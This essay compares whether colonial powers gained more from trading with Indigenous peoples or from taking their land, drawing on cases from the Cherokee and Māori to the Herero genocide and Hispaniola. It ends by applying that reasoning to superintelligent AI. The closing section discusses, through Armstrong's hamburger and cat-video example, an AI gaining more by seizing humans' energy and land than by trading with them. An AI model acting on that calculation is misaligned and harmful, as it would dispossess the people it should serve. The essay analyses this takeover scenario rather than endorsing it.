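In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed the Treaty of New Echota, which exchanged the nation's eastern land for $5 million and territory in the west. The Cherokee government said the signers had no authority to do so, but the Senate approved the treaty by one vote. In 1838 soldiers and militiamen rounded up most of the Cherokee who had stayed and sent them to what is now Oklahoma. Thousands died in the camps or on the journey, now known as the Trail of Tears.

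In Michigan Territory, by contrast, Governor Lewis Cass intervened in 1817 after Native communities complained that surveyors were ignoring land that a treaty had reserved for them. He ordered the surveyors to respect the boundaries, which enclosed the sites of ancient villages, and to hire an interpreter to answer the owners' questions. He wanted them to do the work, if possible, "in a manner satisfactory to the Indians themselves".

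By the late 1830s, officials were encouraging the same communities to move west. Some sent representatives to look at the land on offer, and a few agreed to go, but others refused outright. Only 651 people, about 8% of a Native population of between 7,600 and 8,300, ever moved west. About 6,000 Native people still lived in Michigan in 1850. Some lived on reservations, while others had bought land at the government's public sales with savings from their annuities, the yearly payments for land they had given up.

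Carlos and colleagues think Michigan's Native communities probably resisted removal more successfully because the soil and climate made settlers want the land less. The annuities may also have helped by bringing money into the region, and some white communities supported Native petitions against removal. A shopkeeper whose Native customers were paid in federal silver would have lost business if they were removed, and the land they left behind might have been worth little to him.

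The contrast counts against the idea that farming the land well or adopting the settlers' institutions would persuade the United States to let people stay. The Cherokee had done both, and the United States still expelled them from land that cotton planters and miners wanted. But the contrast doesn't show that the value of land was the cause, because the cases also differed in other ways. The Cherokee faced a state government determined to expel them, and Michigan's communities could cross into Canada if soldiers came for them.

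### What the Treasury earned

The federal government had its own trading business, so we can compare what it earned from trade with what it earned from land. From 1795 to 1822 it ran a chain of trading houses that sold cloth, tools and other goods to Native customers, mainly in exchange for furs. Congress intended the houses to cover their costs, not to make a large profit. They were supposed to win Native nations away from British traders, and Jefferson hoped that customers who ran up debts would agree to sell land to pay what they owed.

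The capital that Congress provided for the trading houses never exceeded $300,000. A healthy 10% return on all of it would have earned the government $30,000 a year. Sales of public land brought in about $2.3 million in 1830 and nearly $25 million in 1836, at the height of a speculative boom, when they made up almost half of all federal revenue.

This comparison understates the value of trade to Americans because it leaves out the profits of private fur companies. It also overstates the gain from land because it does not subtract what the government spent on treaties, surveys and wars before selling it. Still, a Treasury official reading the accounts would have seen that Native land was an important source of income and trade with its owners was not.

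The removals of the 1830s were much less profitable than the land sales suggest. In *Unworthy Republic* (2020), the historian Claudio Saunt estimated that the United States spent about $75 million to expel some 80,000 people. Selling their land brought in close to $80 million. On these figures, the government gained only about $5 million, not counting the losses of the people it expelled.

Georgia gave much of the Cherokee land within its borders to its own citizens in a lottery in 1832, six years before the soldiers came, so the federal government did not get to sell it. The winners paid a small fee, while taxpayers across the country paid for the treaty and the army. Jefferson had warned Campbell in 1792 about settlers gaining land at taxpayers' expense, but he had expected the government to send its soldiers against the settlers.

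Florida was a worse bargain. The United States fought the Seminole there from 1835 to 1842, and historians commonly put the cost at $30 million to $40 million. Few settlers yet wanted the swamps where much of the fighting happened, though slaveholders wanted to recover people who had escaped to Seminole country. When the government gave up the war, several hundred Seminole still lived in Florida.

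## Did trading make a people safer?

The Cherokee had productive farms, and the United States still expelled them. Farming and trade might have protected people like them in two ways. A stronger neighbour may leave a people alone because it profits from dealing with them, or trade may make them harder to conquer. In the decision rule, profitable exchange raises *T*, the value of continued trade. Guns, money and skills gained through trade raise *C*, the cost of conquest, or lower *p*, the chance that it succeeds.

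### Smith's hope for commerce

Adam Smith made the second argument in Book IV, chapter 7 of *Wealth of Nations* (1776). He called the discovery of America and of the sea route to the East Indies the two greatest events in history. He thought they should have benefited everyone, but that native peoples had suffered misfortunes far greater than any commercial gain. He attributed these misfortunes to an accident of timing. Europeans were then so much stronger that they could commit "every sort of injustice" with impunity.

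Smith hoped that native peoples might grow stronger, or Europeans weaker, until all reached an "equality of courage and force". Mutual fear would then make nations respect one another's rights. He thought nothing was more likely to bring this about than commerce among all countries, and his reason was that commerce spreads knowledge and improvements of every kind, not that it is profitable.

Smith had reasons not to rely on profit. Bréban and Dellemotte, in *Remote Encounters of a Distant Kind*, connect the passage to his view, expressed elsewhere, that pride and the love of domination make people prefer ordering others about to persuading them. Smith also believed that no nation had ever willingly given up a province, however little revenue it brought in and however troublesome it was to govern.

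But Smith's hope is harder to share given Book V of the same book, where he argued that guns favour rich nations because they cost so much. In ancient times poor nations had often threatened rich ones, and gunpowder reversed this. Commerce therefore protects a weak people only if it makes them rich enough to afford something close to their neighbour's army before the neighbour attacks. Smith did not say when the equality he hoped for would arrive, and Bréban and Dellemotte conclude that it never fully did.

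### Muskets for flax

New Zealand is a good test of both arguments because its Indigenous people, the Māori, traded eagerly and on a large scale. Early in the nineteenth century, whalers created a huge market for potatoes from the north of the country. A flax trade with Australia began in the 1820s and peaked in the early 1830s, according to Te Ara, the national encyclopedia. Many sellers wanted muskets in return, and could give as much as a ton of dressed flax for a single one.

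Northern tribes were visited by the most ships and got the most guns. In 1821 Hongi Hika, a leader of the northern Ngāpuhi, began expeditions against tribes that had very few guns. The fighting spread across the country, and estimates of the dead run as high as 20,000. Tribes that had lived around what is now Auckland took refuge further south for more than a decade. As on the Great Plains, trade protected the people who got weapons first and endangered their neighbours.

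The wars died down in the 1830s, partly because most tribes had muskets by then, so attacking was dangerous for the attackers too. This was roughly the equality of force that Smith had in mind, but thousands of people died before the tribes reached it.

It also affected what the British could do. In 1840 many chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. The English text gave the Crown sovereignty, while the Māori text promised the chiefs continued authority over their lands and people. War broke out in the north in 1845. Māori who had learned to fight with muskets built forts with trenches that sheltered them from artillery. When British troops tried to storm the fort at Ōhaeawai that July, the defenders killed or wounded more than 100 of them.

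Auckland, then the capital, had only 3,635 people. Settlers feared that the northern fighters would join the Tainui tribes of Waikato, the region to the south, and destroy the town. Northern envoys did ask for help, but the leading Tainui chief, Te Wherowhero, told them, "You must fight me if you come on to Auckland." In 1849 the government made this protection official by giving more than 120 Tainui men and their families land at Māngere, near the town, in return for military service (Vincent O'Malley, *The great war for NZ broke out less than 50 km from Queen St*, 2016).

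O'Malley told Waatea News (*Contest for New Zealand played out in Waikato War*, 2016) that until about the 1860s, Māori and settlers had to get along because each had things the other wanted but could not take by force. This closely resembles White's account of the middle ground around the Great Lakes.

### The farms that fed Auckland

Settlers also needed Māori food. In 1844 an Auckland newspaper wrote that without cheap Māori provisions, settlers would have been "literally starved out of the country". Māori owned most of the ships that traded along the North Island's coast, and between 1846 and 1860 Māori had 37 flour mills built in Auckland province alone, according to Te Ara's *Early diet*.

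Much of the wheat came from Waikato. George Grey, the governor, toured the region in 1849 and reported that he had "never seen a more thriving or contented population". *Te Rohe Potae Political Engagement, 1840-1863* (O'Malley, 2010), a study for the tribunal that investigates breaches of the treaty, collects many such reports. Around the village of Otawhao in 1850, Māori farmers were cultivating 1,317 acres, with crops worth an estimated £11,151. In 1852 the colony's surveyor general found that the European traders who used to live in Māori villages had left because they could no longer make a profit there. Villagers now worked out the value of a pig or a load of firewood themselves, and questioned every visitor about prices in town.

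In 1855 the Waikato tribes produced 203,120 bushels of wheat and 600 tons of potatoes. With a small crop of oats, the harvest was worth £105,472, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Learning the Arts of Capitalism*, a 1959 magazine article. To get it to market, crews paddled loaded canoes down the Waikato River and up a tributary, dragged them overland to Manukau Harbour and paddled across it. Long lines of men and women then carried the produce into Auckland on foot. Merchants shipped some of it on to the goldfields of California and Australia.

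The missionary John Morgan, who helped set up many of these farms, believed that prosperous Māori farmers would come to find peace with the British "indispensable to their own prosperity". He was probably right, but that didn't mean the British would come to see peace with Māori as necessary for British prosperity.

Early in 1856 the price of wheat collapsed. Many Australian gold diggers had turned from mining to farming, and their harvest was so good that Australia no longer needed New Zealand grain. Māori growers suspected that buyers were cheating them and held back their crops. The Meeting Place's *Pioneering Exporters* (2014) reprints the response of the government's Māori-language newspaper, which told them to sell. The newspaper added that New Zealand could get ample supplies from California if it ever ran short of food, in effect telling Māori farmers that the colony could replace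 them. Wheat exports recovered in 1857 but had stopped by 1860.

O'Malley thinks historians have probably exaggerated the downturn in Waikato. Māori went on building mills after 1856, and in late 1859 a missionary described a thriving economy there. But settlers outnumbered Māori for the first time in 1858, and as their numbers rose they depended less each year on Māori produce and wanted more Māori land.

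A rough calculation suggests that the land was worth more to the colony than the trade. The produce was worth £105,472 in 1855, but the colony gained much less than that because buyers had to pay for the food. If merchants' profits and consumers' savings came to a tenth of that sum each year, the trade would be worth about £211,000 at a discount rate of 5%. The government eventually kept 887,808 acres of Waikato land, which would be worth about £444,000 at 10 shillings an acre. The trade would be worth more than the land only if the colony's yearly gain came to over a fifth of the value of the produce. The calculation overstates the gain from taking the land because it leaves out the cost of a war, but it may also overstate the value of the trade because it treats 1855, when wheat prices were high, as a normal year.

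### Why the government invaded Waikato

By the 1850s many Māori worried about how fast they were losing land, and nearly all Māori were unable to vote for the colony's new parliament because voting rights depended on European forms of land tenure. In 1858 several tribes made Te Wherowhero the first Māori King. Chiefs placed their land under his authority so that nobody could sell it. Supporters of the King movement, or Kīngitanga, said they did not mean to challenge Queen Victoria, but officials decided they could not tolerate the movement.

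Forest and swamps still gave Waikato some protection. Grey, who returned as governor in 1861, complained that they made an overland invasion almost impossible. He then had a road built from Auckland to the Waikato frontier, which made conquest easier.

The profits of trade may have done more than the government did to restrain Waikato. From March to June 1863 most British troops were away fighting in Taranaki, to the southwest, and Auckland was almost defenceless. According to John Gorst, a British official who had lived in Waikato, the Ngāti Maniapoto leader Rewi Maniapoto wanted to attack the town, but other Kīngitanga leaders held him back for two and a half months. Gorst thought an attack would have violated their principles. O'Malley points out that it would also have destroyed the main market for their produce.

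The government chose differently. On 5 May the premier, Alfred Domett, proposed confiscating the land of Māori "in a state of rebellion", according to Te Ara. On 9 July Grey ordered Māori living between Auckland and Waikato to swear allegiance to the Queen and hand over their weapons, or leave.

Nobody in the King's tribes had closer ties to the settlers' economy than these people. Tāmati Ngāpora, the King's uncle, lived at Māngere and earned a large income by renting land to neighbouring farmers. When an official reached the village of Ihumātao with Grey's order, many of its residents were selling poultry in the nearby port of Onehunga. Nearly all of them refused the oath because they would not abandon their relatives in Waikato. At Tuakau, a prosperous village with a water mill, 300 soldiers drove the inhabitants into their canoes. Settlers later looted many of the empty houses and sold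 the livestock in Auckland.

British troops crossed the Mangatāwhiri River, the boundary of Kīngitanga territory, on 12 July. More than 12,000 imperial soldiers eventually took part in the war, nearly two-thirds as many as the Tainui population in 1844. The fighting in Waikato was over by April 1864. One of the Māori killed had sent Queen Victoria a bag of flour from his own mill in 1849. She had sent him two paintings of her family in return, and the troops who attacked his village looted them.

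Historians have disagreed about whether the government fought mainly for land or for control. James Belich emphasised control in *The New Zealand Wars* (1986), arguing that the British wanted to turn the sovereignty they claimed on paper into real authority over Māori districts. A letter that the politician F. D. Bell wrote days before the invasion supports this. Bell thought fighting in Taranaki had achieved nothing, and that only a battle in Waikato could settle "the question of the Queen's authority". *Remembering the Waikato War, Te Riri ki Tainui* (O'Malley, 2024) also presents the war as a contest between two visions of the country, settler dominance and partnership.

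Timing is part of the evidence that the government invaded for land. Grey and his ministers planned the confiscation before the invasion, and by August they were recruiting soldiers with promises of the land they would seize, according to The Spinoff's *Remembering raupatu a forgotten anniversary* (2021). Some members of the government, including Frederick Whitaker and Thomas Russell, later profited as land speculators. But confiscation could serve both aims, because military settlers would guard the frontier and land sales would help pay for the war. The King's authority also kept Waikato land off the market, so a government that wanted the land had to break his power or persuade him to allow sales.

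The fall in wheat prices doesn't explain the conflict by itself. The historian Keith Sinclair showed in the 1950s that it did not directly cause the King movement. It probably mattered more for its effect on the settlers, who now had less to lose by fighting their suppliers.

Waikato's prosperity clearly didn't restrain Grey. He had admired its farms in 1849 and invaded it fourteen years later. It is harder to show that the farms made him or the settlers want the land more. Settlers wanted fertile land, and the wheat fields and orchards showed that Waikato had it, but surveyors could have told them the same. Smith expected commerce to spread knowledge to the weaker side, but contact with Waikato also gave the British information that helped them plan the invasion. Morgan, the missionary who had encouraged the farms, secretly reported on the tribes' movements. He also drew the government a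 detailed map of the ways into the district and advised it on the best route for troops.

### Who lost their land

The New Zealand Settlements Act, passed in December 1863, let the government confiscate land from any tribe, or part of a tribe, that it judged to have rebelled. *Legacy of war*, on the government's NZHistory website, gives the figures for Waikato.

| Waikato land | Acres | Share |
|---|---|---|
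| Confiscated at first | 1,202,172 | 100% |
| "Returned" to Māori | 314,364 | 26% |
| Kept by the government | 887,808 | 74% |

The returned land was meant for people officials judged not to have rebelled, but the Waikato-Tainui tribes argue that some of it went to Māori who were not its rightful owners. Across the country, the government confiscated more than three million acres under the act, according to The Spinoff's *The New Zealand Wars*.

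Loyalty also gave Māori little protection. According to NZHistory, the Waikato tribes lost almost all their land, but Māori who were neutral or supported the government lost land as well. A royal commission set up in 1926 found that the Waikato confiscation had been excessive and recommended paying £3,000 a year in compensation. In 1995 the Crown apologised for the invasion and agreed to a settlement worth $170 million, which O'Malley puts at 1.7% of the land's value without improvements.

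### A people who hardly traded

The Beothuk of Newfoundland had very little regular trade with Europeans. Most Native peoples in North America sold furs to get metal tools, but the Beothuk could get metal without hunting for furs, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *The Beothuk*. European fishermen at first came only for the season, and the Beothuk scavenged metal from their abandoned and wrecked boats. Hakai Magazine's *Trial by Fire* describes some friendly trade and shared meals in this period, before kidnappings and gunfights soured relations.

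The Hudson's Bay Company relied on Native hunters for its furs, but fishermen in Newfoundland could catch cod without the Beothuk's help. Saltscapes' *The Beothuks of Newfoundland disappeared in part because they had nothing European settlers wanted* argues that this made the Beothuk seem a mere nuisance.

Pastore's *The Collapse of the Beothuk World* explains that the Beothuk used nearly the whole island before Europeans arrived. As English settlement grew in the eighteenth century, settlers increasingly kept them from the bays where they fished, and white trappers moved into the interior. By the early 1800s, the survivors lived along a single river system with too little food. AMMSA's *Footprints* puts their numbers at about 300 in the mid-1700s, 72 in 1811 and roughly a dozen in 1823. Shanawdithit, the last known Beothuk, died in 1829, though some people today dispute that every Beothuk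 line ended with her.

This history shows that keeping to themselves didn't protect the Beothuk, but it doesn't show that trade would have saved them. Tuberculosis killed many of them, and closer contact might have spread it sooner. They lived in bands of perhaps 35 to 50 people, so a few deaths could leave a group without enough hunters. The Tainui tribes, by contrast, had 18,400 people in 1844. Violence also discouraged trade, so the lack of trade was partly a result of hostility as well as a possible cause of it.

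We also can't tell from the Beothuk whether being profitable to settlers or being able to fight them did more to protect a people, because the Beothuk were neither. Settlers lost no income when the Beothuk disappeared, and without regular trade the Beothuk had no steady supply of guns and powder.

### Profit or strength?

New Zealand offers better evidence, although both kinds of protection weakened there at about the same time. In the 1840s the colony needed Māori food and feared Māori fighters. By 1863 it could buy food elsewhere and had thousands of British soldiers. We therefore can't tell from the change over time which mattered more, but two groups of Māori had one kind of protection without much of the other.

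The people of Māngere and the nearby villages sold food to Auckland and rented land to its farmers. But the settlers around them greatly outnumbered them, and they had no means of resisting an army. The government removed them within days. Officials were much more hostile to Ngāti Maniapoto, to the south, yet the tribe kept its heartland beyond the Pūniu River. The Kīngitanga's fighters had taken defensive positions there after their defeats in Waikato, and British troops did not follow them. The government could not open the district to settlers until the 1880s, when it negotiated with the chiefs for a railway.

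Ngāti Maniapoto's land was also more rugged, so part of the explanation may be that settlers wanted it less. Even so, these cases support Smith's argument about strength better than the argument about profit. A profitable trade protected Māori only while the colony had no cheaper source of food, and it did not protect the people of Māngere once the government had decided on war.

But trade was an unreliable way to become strong enough. From 1845 the colony restricted sales of guns and powder to Māori. It relaxed the rules in 1857, but Māori still depended on Europeans for both. Waikato also had to pay for its weapons out of its harvests, while the colony could call on an army funded largely by British taxpayers. Forty years of trade had made the Waikato tribes richer and better armed, but Britain could afford far more soldiers and guns than they could, as Smith's remarks about the cost of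 firearms would suggest.

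## Did taking pay, and did colonial powers act on what paid?

British taxpayers funded much of the army that invaded Waikato, but the colonial government, its military settlers and a few speculators got the land. The decision rule doesn't account for this difference between who paid and who gained, because it treats the taker as a single agent. It also assumes that the taker chooses whatever is more profitable, but some of those who carried out conquests cared about other things more than profit.

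### Smith's bill for the American colonies

Adam Smith thought Britain lost money on its American colonies. British law required the colonists to ship tobacco and certain other goods only to Britain or its possessions, and to buy most of their European goods through Britain. Merchants in this protected trade made high profits. Smith argued that these profits drew capital away from other trades and raised prices, which left most people in Britain worse off. Ricardo doubted that a colonial monopoly had to hurt the mother country.

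Smith also counted the cost of defending the colonies, which Ricardo's example leaves out. He attributed the full cost of the Seven Years' War (1756–63) to them and put it at more than £90 million, about nine times what the government raised in an ordinary year. He added much of the £40 million or more that Britain had spent on the wars with Spain and France that began in 1739. He probably attributed too much of this spending to the colonies, since Britain was also fighting France in Europe and India.

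Smith concluded that under the existing system Britain got "nothing but loss" from ruling its colonies, and he blamed the merchants' influence. He wrote that founding an empire just to create customers made no sense for a nation of shopkeepers but suited "a nation whose government is influenced by shopkeepers". He thought that, besides pride, ministers had a private reason to keep the colonies, since giving them up would leave fewer lucrative posts to hand out.

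American independence tested part of this argument. By the 1790s, British merchants were exporting more to the United States than they had to the colonies before the war, although Britain no longer paid to govern or defend the country. This suggests that Britain didn't need to rule settlers to profit from trading with them. But the settlers lived on land that Native nations had lost, and the trade doesn't show whether taking that land had paid.

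### Did the later empire pay?

In *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986), Davis and Huttenback attempted a much fuller account for 1860 to 1912. They argued that British investors often earned less in the empire than they could have elsewhere, and that Britain spent disproportionately on defence. According to Eugene Rasor's summary of the book, the gains went to the landed and financial elites of south-east England.

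O'Brien (1988), in *The Costs and Benefits of British Imperialism 1846-1914*, considered British society as a whole and was just as sceptical. He argued that the economy did not need the government's huge spending on the empire to grow. He saw the empire as a costly alternative to social reform and economic change at home.

Avner Offer (1993), in *The British Empire, 1870-1914*, disputed both halves of Davis and Huttenback's case. He criticised how they had calculated investors' returns from company accounts, and he found that Britain's defence costs compared well with those of France and Germany. It is also hard to know what Britain would have spent without an empire. Britain imported much of its food and would have needed a strong navy anyway, so only part of the naval budget should be counted as a cost of empire.

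Patrick O'Brien and Leandro Prados de la Escosura later extended the question to European empires over five centuries. They concluded that once free trade had replaced colonial monopolies in the nineteenth century, empires were "at best economically irrelevant" to Europe's long-run growth. This fits the decision rule. A country may have to conquer a place to trade with it when rival powers close their colonies to outsiders, but under free trade it can buy the same cotton or wheat without paying for a garrison.

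The argument has since become political. *Imperial Measurement* (Niemietz, 2024), published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, argues that colonialism and slavery contributed little to Britain's wealth and may have lost the country money. Niemietz estimates that colonial profits could have financed perhaps 7% to 15% of British investment, and that slave-worked sugar plantations added just under 2.5% to the value of the economy at their peak. He also argues that much of the trade could have happened without an empire. In The Times, he cited an estimate that British taxes could have been a quarter lower without the cost of maintaining the empire.

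In *Imperial Mismeasurement* (2024), the historian Alan Lester accused the institute of helping to distort colonial history. He agreed with Niemietz that any such accounting is uncertain, but pointed out that money can't measure all of the empire's effects. The choice of period also matters, because a study that starts in 1860 leaves out the first century of the East India Company's revenue from Bengal. None of these national balances subtracts what the colonised lost.

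These disputes are about Britain as a whole. Nobody involved denies that some people in Britain profited greatly, and even the institute's summary of Niemietz's book calls imperialism "extremely lucrative for some people".

### How a losing policy survives

Suppose holding a colony costs £10 million a year, split equally among ten million taxpayers, and earns £6 million a year for 3,000 investors. The country loses £4 million a year. Each investor gains £2,000, minus £1 in tax, while every other taxpayer loses £1. An investor has good reason to write to ministers, pay for pamphlets and stand for Parliament. A taxpayer who gave up a day's work to protest would lose more than the policy costs him. Mancur Olson made the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at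 stake.

Investors who control the decision will count only their own share of the cost, which here is £3,000 in taxes. The American settlers who wanted taxpayers to fund an Indian war did the same.

British policy on slavery shows how far a government could go to benefit slaveholders at the public's expense. For decades, Parliament taxed foreign sugar more heavily than sugar from British colonies, which raised prices for British consumers and income for Caribbean planters. When it abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it voted slaveholders £20 million in compensation, about 40% of the government's annual spending, and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

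The burden was also uneven within the empire. Canada and Australia had elected governments that could refuse to raise taxes for imperial defence, and they paid little towards it. Indians had no such power, and their taxes paid for the Indian Army and the British troops stationed in India. Offer thought the unequal shares reflected what each part of the empire required. But political power must have mattered too, since a colony that could refuse to pay was much more likely to get its defence cheaply.

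### The governor's objection

In German South West Africa, now Namibia, an official made the economic case for restraint, and his superiors overruled him. Germany had acquired the territory in 1884. Zimmerer (2024), in *The First Genocide of the Twentieth Century*, writes that Chancellor Otto von Bismarck had rejected formal colonies until an enthusiastic public changed his mind. South West Africa was the only German colony that seemed suitable for large-scale European settlement.

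Theodor Leutwein, the governor, wanted to build an economy on mining, cattle and African labour. He made alliances with African leaders while settlers gradually acquired their land. The Herero herded cattle in the centre of the country. Kalb's *Access and Destruction* quotes figures of perhaps 60,000 to 80,000 Herero and only 4,640 German colonists living among them. In January 1904, after years of fraud, violence and loss of land, the Herero rose against German rule. They killed 123 Germans in the first raids, though their leaders had ordered them to spare women, children and missionaries.

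Settlers and soldiers began calling for the extermination of the Herero. On 23 February Leutwein wrote to the Colonial Department in Berlin to warn against these "ill-considered voices". He argued that a people of 60,000 to 70,000 "could not be exterminated just like that", and that the colony still needed the Herero as "small-scale cattle breeders and particularly as labourers". But he also wanted them "politically dead", without weapons or institutions of their own, and confined to reserves only just large enough to live on.

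Berlin gave command of the war to General Lothar von Trotha, who had a reputation for ruthlessness from campaigns in East Africa and China. When Trotha arrived, Leutwein urged him to negotiate and repeated that the colony needed Herero labour. Trotha replied that South West Africa was supposed to be a colony for white settlers, who should do the work themselves. In terms of the decision rule, the two men disagreed about whether Herero workers could be replaced. But Trotha also believed in a coming "race war", and he expected it to be expensive. In a statement quoted in *The Herero genocide* (Gewald, 2003), he said he would destroy the African tribes with streams of blood and "streams of money".

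On 11 August 1904, Trotha attacked at Ohamakari, near the Waterberg, where many Herero had gathered with their families and herds, apparently expecting a peace offer. Most broke through the German lines and fled east into the Omaheke, a largely waterless region. German troops drove them further in and occupied the waterholes along the region's edge.

On 2 October, Trotha announced that his soldiers would shoot any Herero man they found within German territory, armed or not, and would no longer take in women or children. He told his troops to fire over the heads of women and children to make them run, but they could only run back into the desert. Two days later he wrote to the General Staff in Berlin that he completely disagreed with Leutwein, who thought the colony needed Herero labour, and that he believed "the nation as such must be destroyed".

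Historians disagree about how the campaign became a genocide. Isabel Hull emphasises the German army's habits and its difficulties in the field, while Zimmerer thinks that before the battle Trotha already meant to destroy the Herero. On either account, the colony's need for workers did not restrain the army.

Wilhelm II revoked the order in December. German History in Documents and Images, an online archive, mentions a public outcry in Germany, but Zimmerer gives more weight to military reasons. The troops were falling ill and could not seal off such a large desert, and the Nama in the south had joined the war. Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the General Staff, still approved of Trotha's aim and objected only that Trotha lacked the power to achieve it.

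The army then put the surviving Herero, and later many Nama, into concentration camps and made them work. By the army's own count, 7,682 prisoners died in the camps between October 1904 and March 1907, which was between 30% and 50% of those held. On Shark Island, nearly 500 Nama men started blasting rock to build a quay, but so many fell ill or died that the work had to stop. The authorities could have improved the food or moved the camp to the mainland, but they did neither until April 1907, when a new commander, Ludwig von Estorff, moved the camp and the death rate fell sharply.

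Hans Tecklenburg, the deputy governor, acknowledged in 1905 that so many deaths were an economic loss. But he also expected the prisoners' suffering to discourage rebellion for generations. A taker that thinks this way can accept the loss of workers it would otherwise prefer to keep alive, because it expects rule to be cheaper later.

Gewald estimates that at least 80% of the Herero had died by 1908. If there were 60,000 to 80,000 Herero before the war, roughly 48,000 to 64,000 died. The population figures are uncertain because they derive from rough estimates that missionaries made in the 1870s.

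### Looking for workers

In 1903, the German authorities let recruiters for South Africa's gold mines take just over 1,000 workers out of German South-West Africa. A year later they were bringing workers in. Beinart's *Cape Workers in German South-West Africa, 1904-1912* describes how recruiters offered men from the Cape Colony £5 a month to drive wagons for the army and build railways, when the mines paid £3. Probably about 10,000 of them worked there in the peak years. Paying that many men the promised wage would have cost £600,000 a year, not counting their passage and food. Employers often paid less than they had promised, and overseers beat and sometimes shot the workers.

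The genocide explains only part of this demand. The army needed drivers because it was at war, and railways, a copper mine and the discovery of diamonds in 1908 would have required more workers anyway. But the Germans had killed or imprisoned many of the people who might have done the work. Gewald (2003), in *Near death in the streets of Karibib*, writes that the Ovambo, who lived in the north, began moving south to work only after the genocide had created a labour shortage.

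According to Zimmerer's *Planning Frenzy*, the labor shortage held back the colony's economy until German rule ended in 1915. In 1911, officials estimated that employers needed another 15,000 workers, equal to nearly two-thirds of the 23,227 African men of working age in the area they controlled. Scarce workers can usually ask for better terms, but in 1907 the government had issued rules that made Africans carry passes and take jobs with white employers. In theory, they could choose among employers, but they could no longer live off their own herds and land.

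The settlers did get the land. In 1906 and 1907 the government confiscated everything the Herero had owned and nearly all that the Nama had. But by 1915 only about 15,000 white people lived in the colony, far too few to do the work themselves, as Trotha had imagined they would. Leutwein, whom Berlin had more or less forced out, later wrote bitterly that Germany had spent several hundred million marks and sent thousands of soldiers to wipe out the colony's cattle economy and two-thirds of its African workforce.

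### Replacing people on Hispaniola

Four centuries earlier, Spanish colonists on the Caribbean island of Hispaniola had destroyed the workforce they depended on and then replaced it. The island's inhabitants, the Taíno, grew food and dug for gold for them. Officials assigned groups of Taíno to individual colonists, who could demand their labour. Spanish counts put the number of Taíno at about 60,000 in 1508 and about 26,000 in 1514. By mid-century, observers thought only a few hundred were left, though they probably missed people of mixed descent and those who had escaped to remote areas.

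Disease killed many Taíno, but Livi Bacci (2003) argues in *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe* that blaming epidemics alone distorts the history. The first recorded smallpox epidemic on the island began in late 1518, when most of the Taíno were already dead. Mining took people away from their fields and families, so they grew less food and had fewer children.

The Spanish Crown took a share of the gold, so it had reason to keep the miners alive. In 1512 it issued the Laws of Burgos, which required colonists to give workers 40 days of rest after five months of digging for gold. Colonists largely ignored the laws. Officials could reassign a colonist's workers, as they did on a large scale in 1514, so treating them well might only benefit a rival. Like the rubber companies in the Congo, colonists had reason to take what they could while they had the chance.

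The colonists also looked for substitutes, first by raiding the Bahamas and other islands for captives. They emptied the Bahamas within a few years. In a 1518 dispatch reprinted by the National Humanities Center, the friar Bernardino de Manzanedo relayed to the king arguments for importing enslaved Africans, including that settlers would put down firmer roots if they had property nobody could take from them.

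By the mid-1500s, slave traders were bringing about 2,000 African captives to Hispaniola each year, according to Alan Cambeira, a historian of the island. Records from 1542 show that about 1,200 Spaniards owned between 25,000 and 30,000 enslaved Africans, roughly the number of Taíno that officials counted in 1514.

A master's incentives change when he has a supply of replacement workers. Suppose a worker yields 10 a year for 20 years under bearable conditions, or 15 a year for seven years if the master works him to death. If the master can't replace him, bearable conditions yield 200 in total and working him to death yields only 105, so even a master who cares only about profit will want to keep the worker alive.

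Now suppose he can buy a new worker for 20 whenever one dies. After paying for replacements, he averages about 12 a year by working people to death and 9 by keeping them alive. If a new worker costs 70, he averages 5 by working people to death and 6.5 by keeping them alive. In this example, working people to death earns him more whenever a replacement costs less than about 54.

African captives arrived on Hispaniola in large numbers only after most of the Taíno had died, so they did not cause the first collapse. But buying captives let the colonists go on producing gold and sugar without having to keep their existing workers alive. The price they paid for a replacement also left out most of the harm of slavery, which fell on the captives and the communities that lost them.

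### Neither safe nor always profitable

Leutwein was responsible for the colony and understood what it would lose, but he couldn't stop the war of extermination. The Spanish Crown also stood to gain from keeping the Taíno alive, but it couldn't make the colonists do so. A people can therefore be worth more alive to a colonial power and still be in danger if whoever decides their fate gains by harming them or doesn't care about the loss.

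But these cases also give us reason to doubt that taking paid whenever a power chose it. Germany came nowhere near enriching itself by destroying the Herero, and the United States may have spent more on fighting the Seminole than their land was then worth. Other seizures clearly made money for the taker, including the Dutch company's monopoly on nutmeg and the English company's revenue from Bengal. We have to count everyone's costs to tell whether a conquest paid, but to predict whether a power will attempt one, we need to know what the people giving the orders want and how much of the cost they will bear.

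## What would a powerful AI gain from humans by trade, and what by taking?

Leutwein wanted to keep the Herero alive because the colony needed their labour, while Trotha thought settlers could do the work. People disagree about powerful AI on a similar point. Some expect humans to still have something worth buying. Others think an AI could do without human work and would get more from the land, energy and sunlight that humans use. Both sides mostly mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do any job a person can, or superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than humans at practically every task.

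### Hamburgers and cat videos

The hopeful argument applies Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage to machines. Even an AI that is better than people at everything has limited computing power, so it gains most by using that power where its lead is greatest and buying other things from people. The economist Noah Smith makes a well-known version of this argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, published on Noahpinion. Smith has since stressed that he called such jobs possible, not certain. His argument holds only if AIs don't compete with people for the same scarce resources, such as energy and farmland. The economist David Deming was still defending comparative advantage on a podcast in 2026. His regular opponent on the subject, Tom Cunningham, questions whether it would hold if AI cost nothing and multiplied without limit.

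The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong answered an early version of this argument in 2013. In *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, he imagined a person who needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, and an AI that needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules. The AI saves 10 joules, because it spends 10 on the hamburgers instead of 20 on a video.

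Both sides gain from trade, as Ricardo's principle implies, but the AI gains only 10 joules. If it instead took the 10,000 joules that the person spent on that one video, it could make 500 videos.

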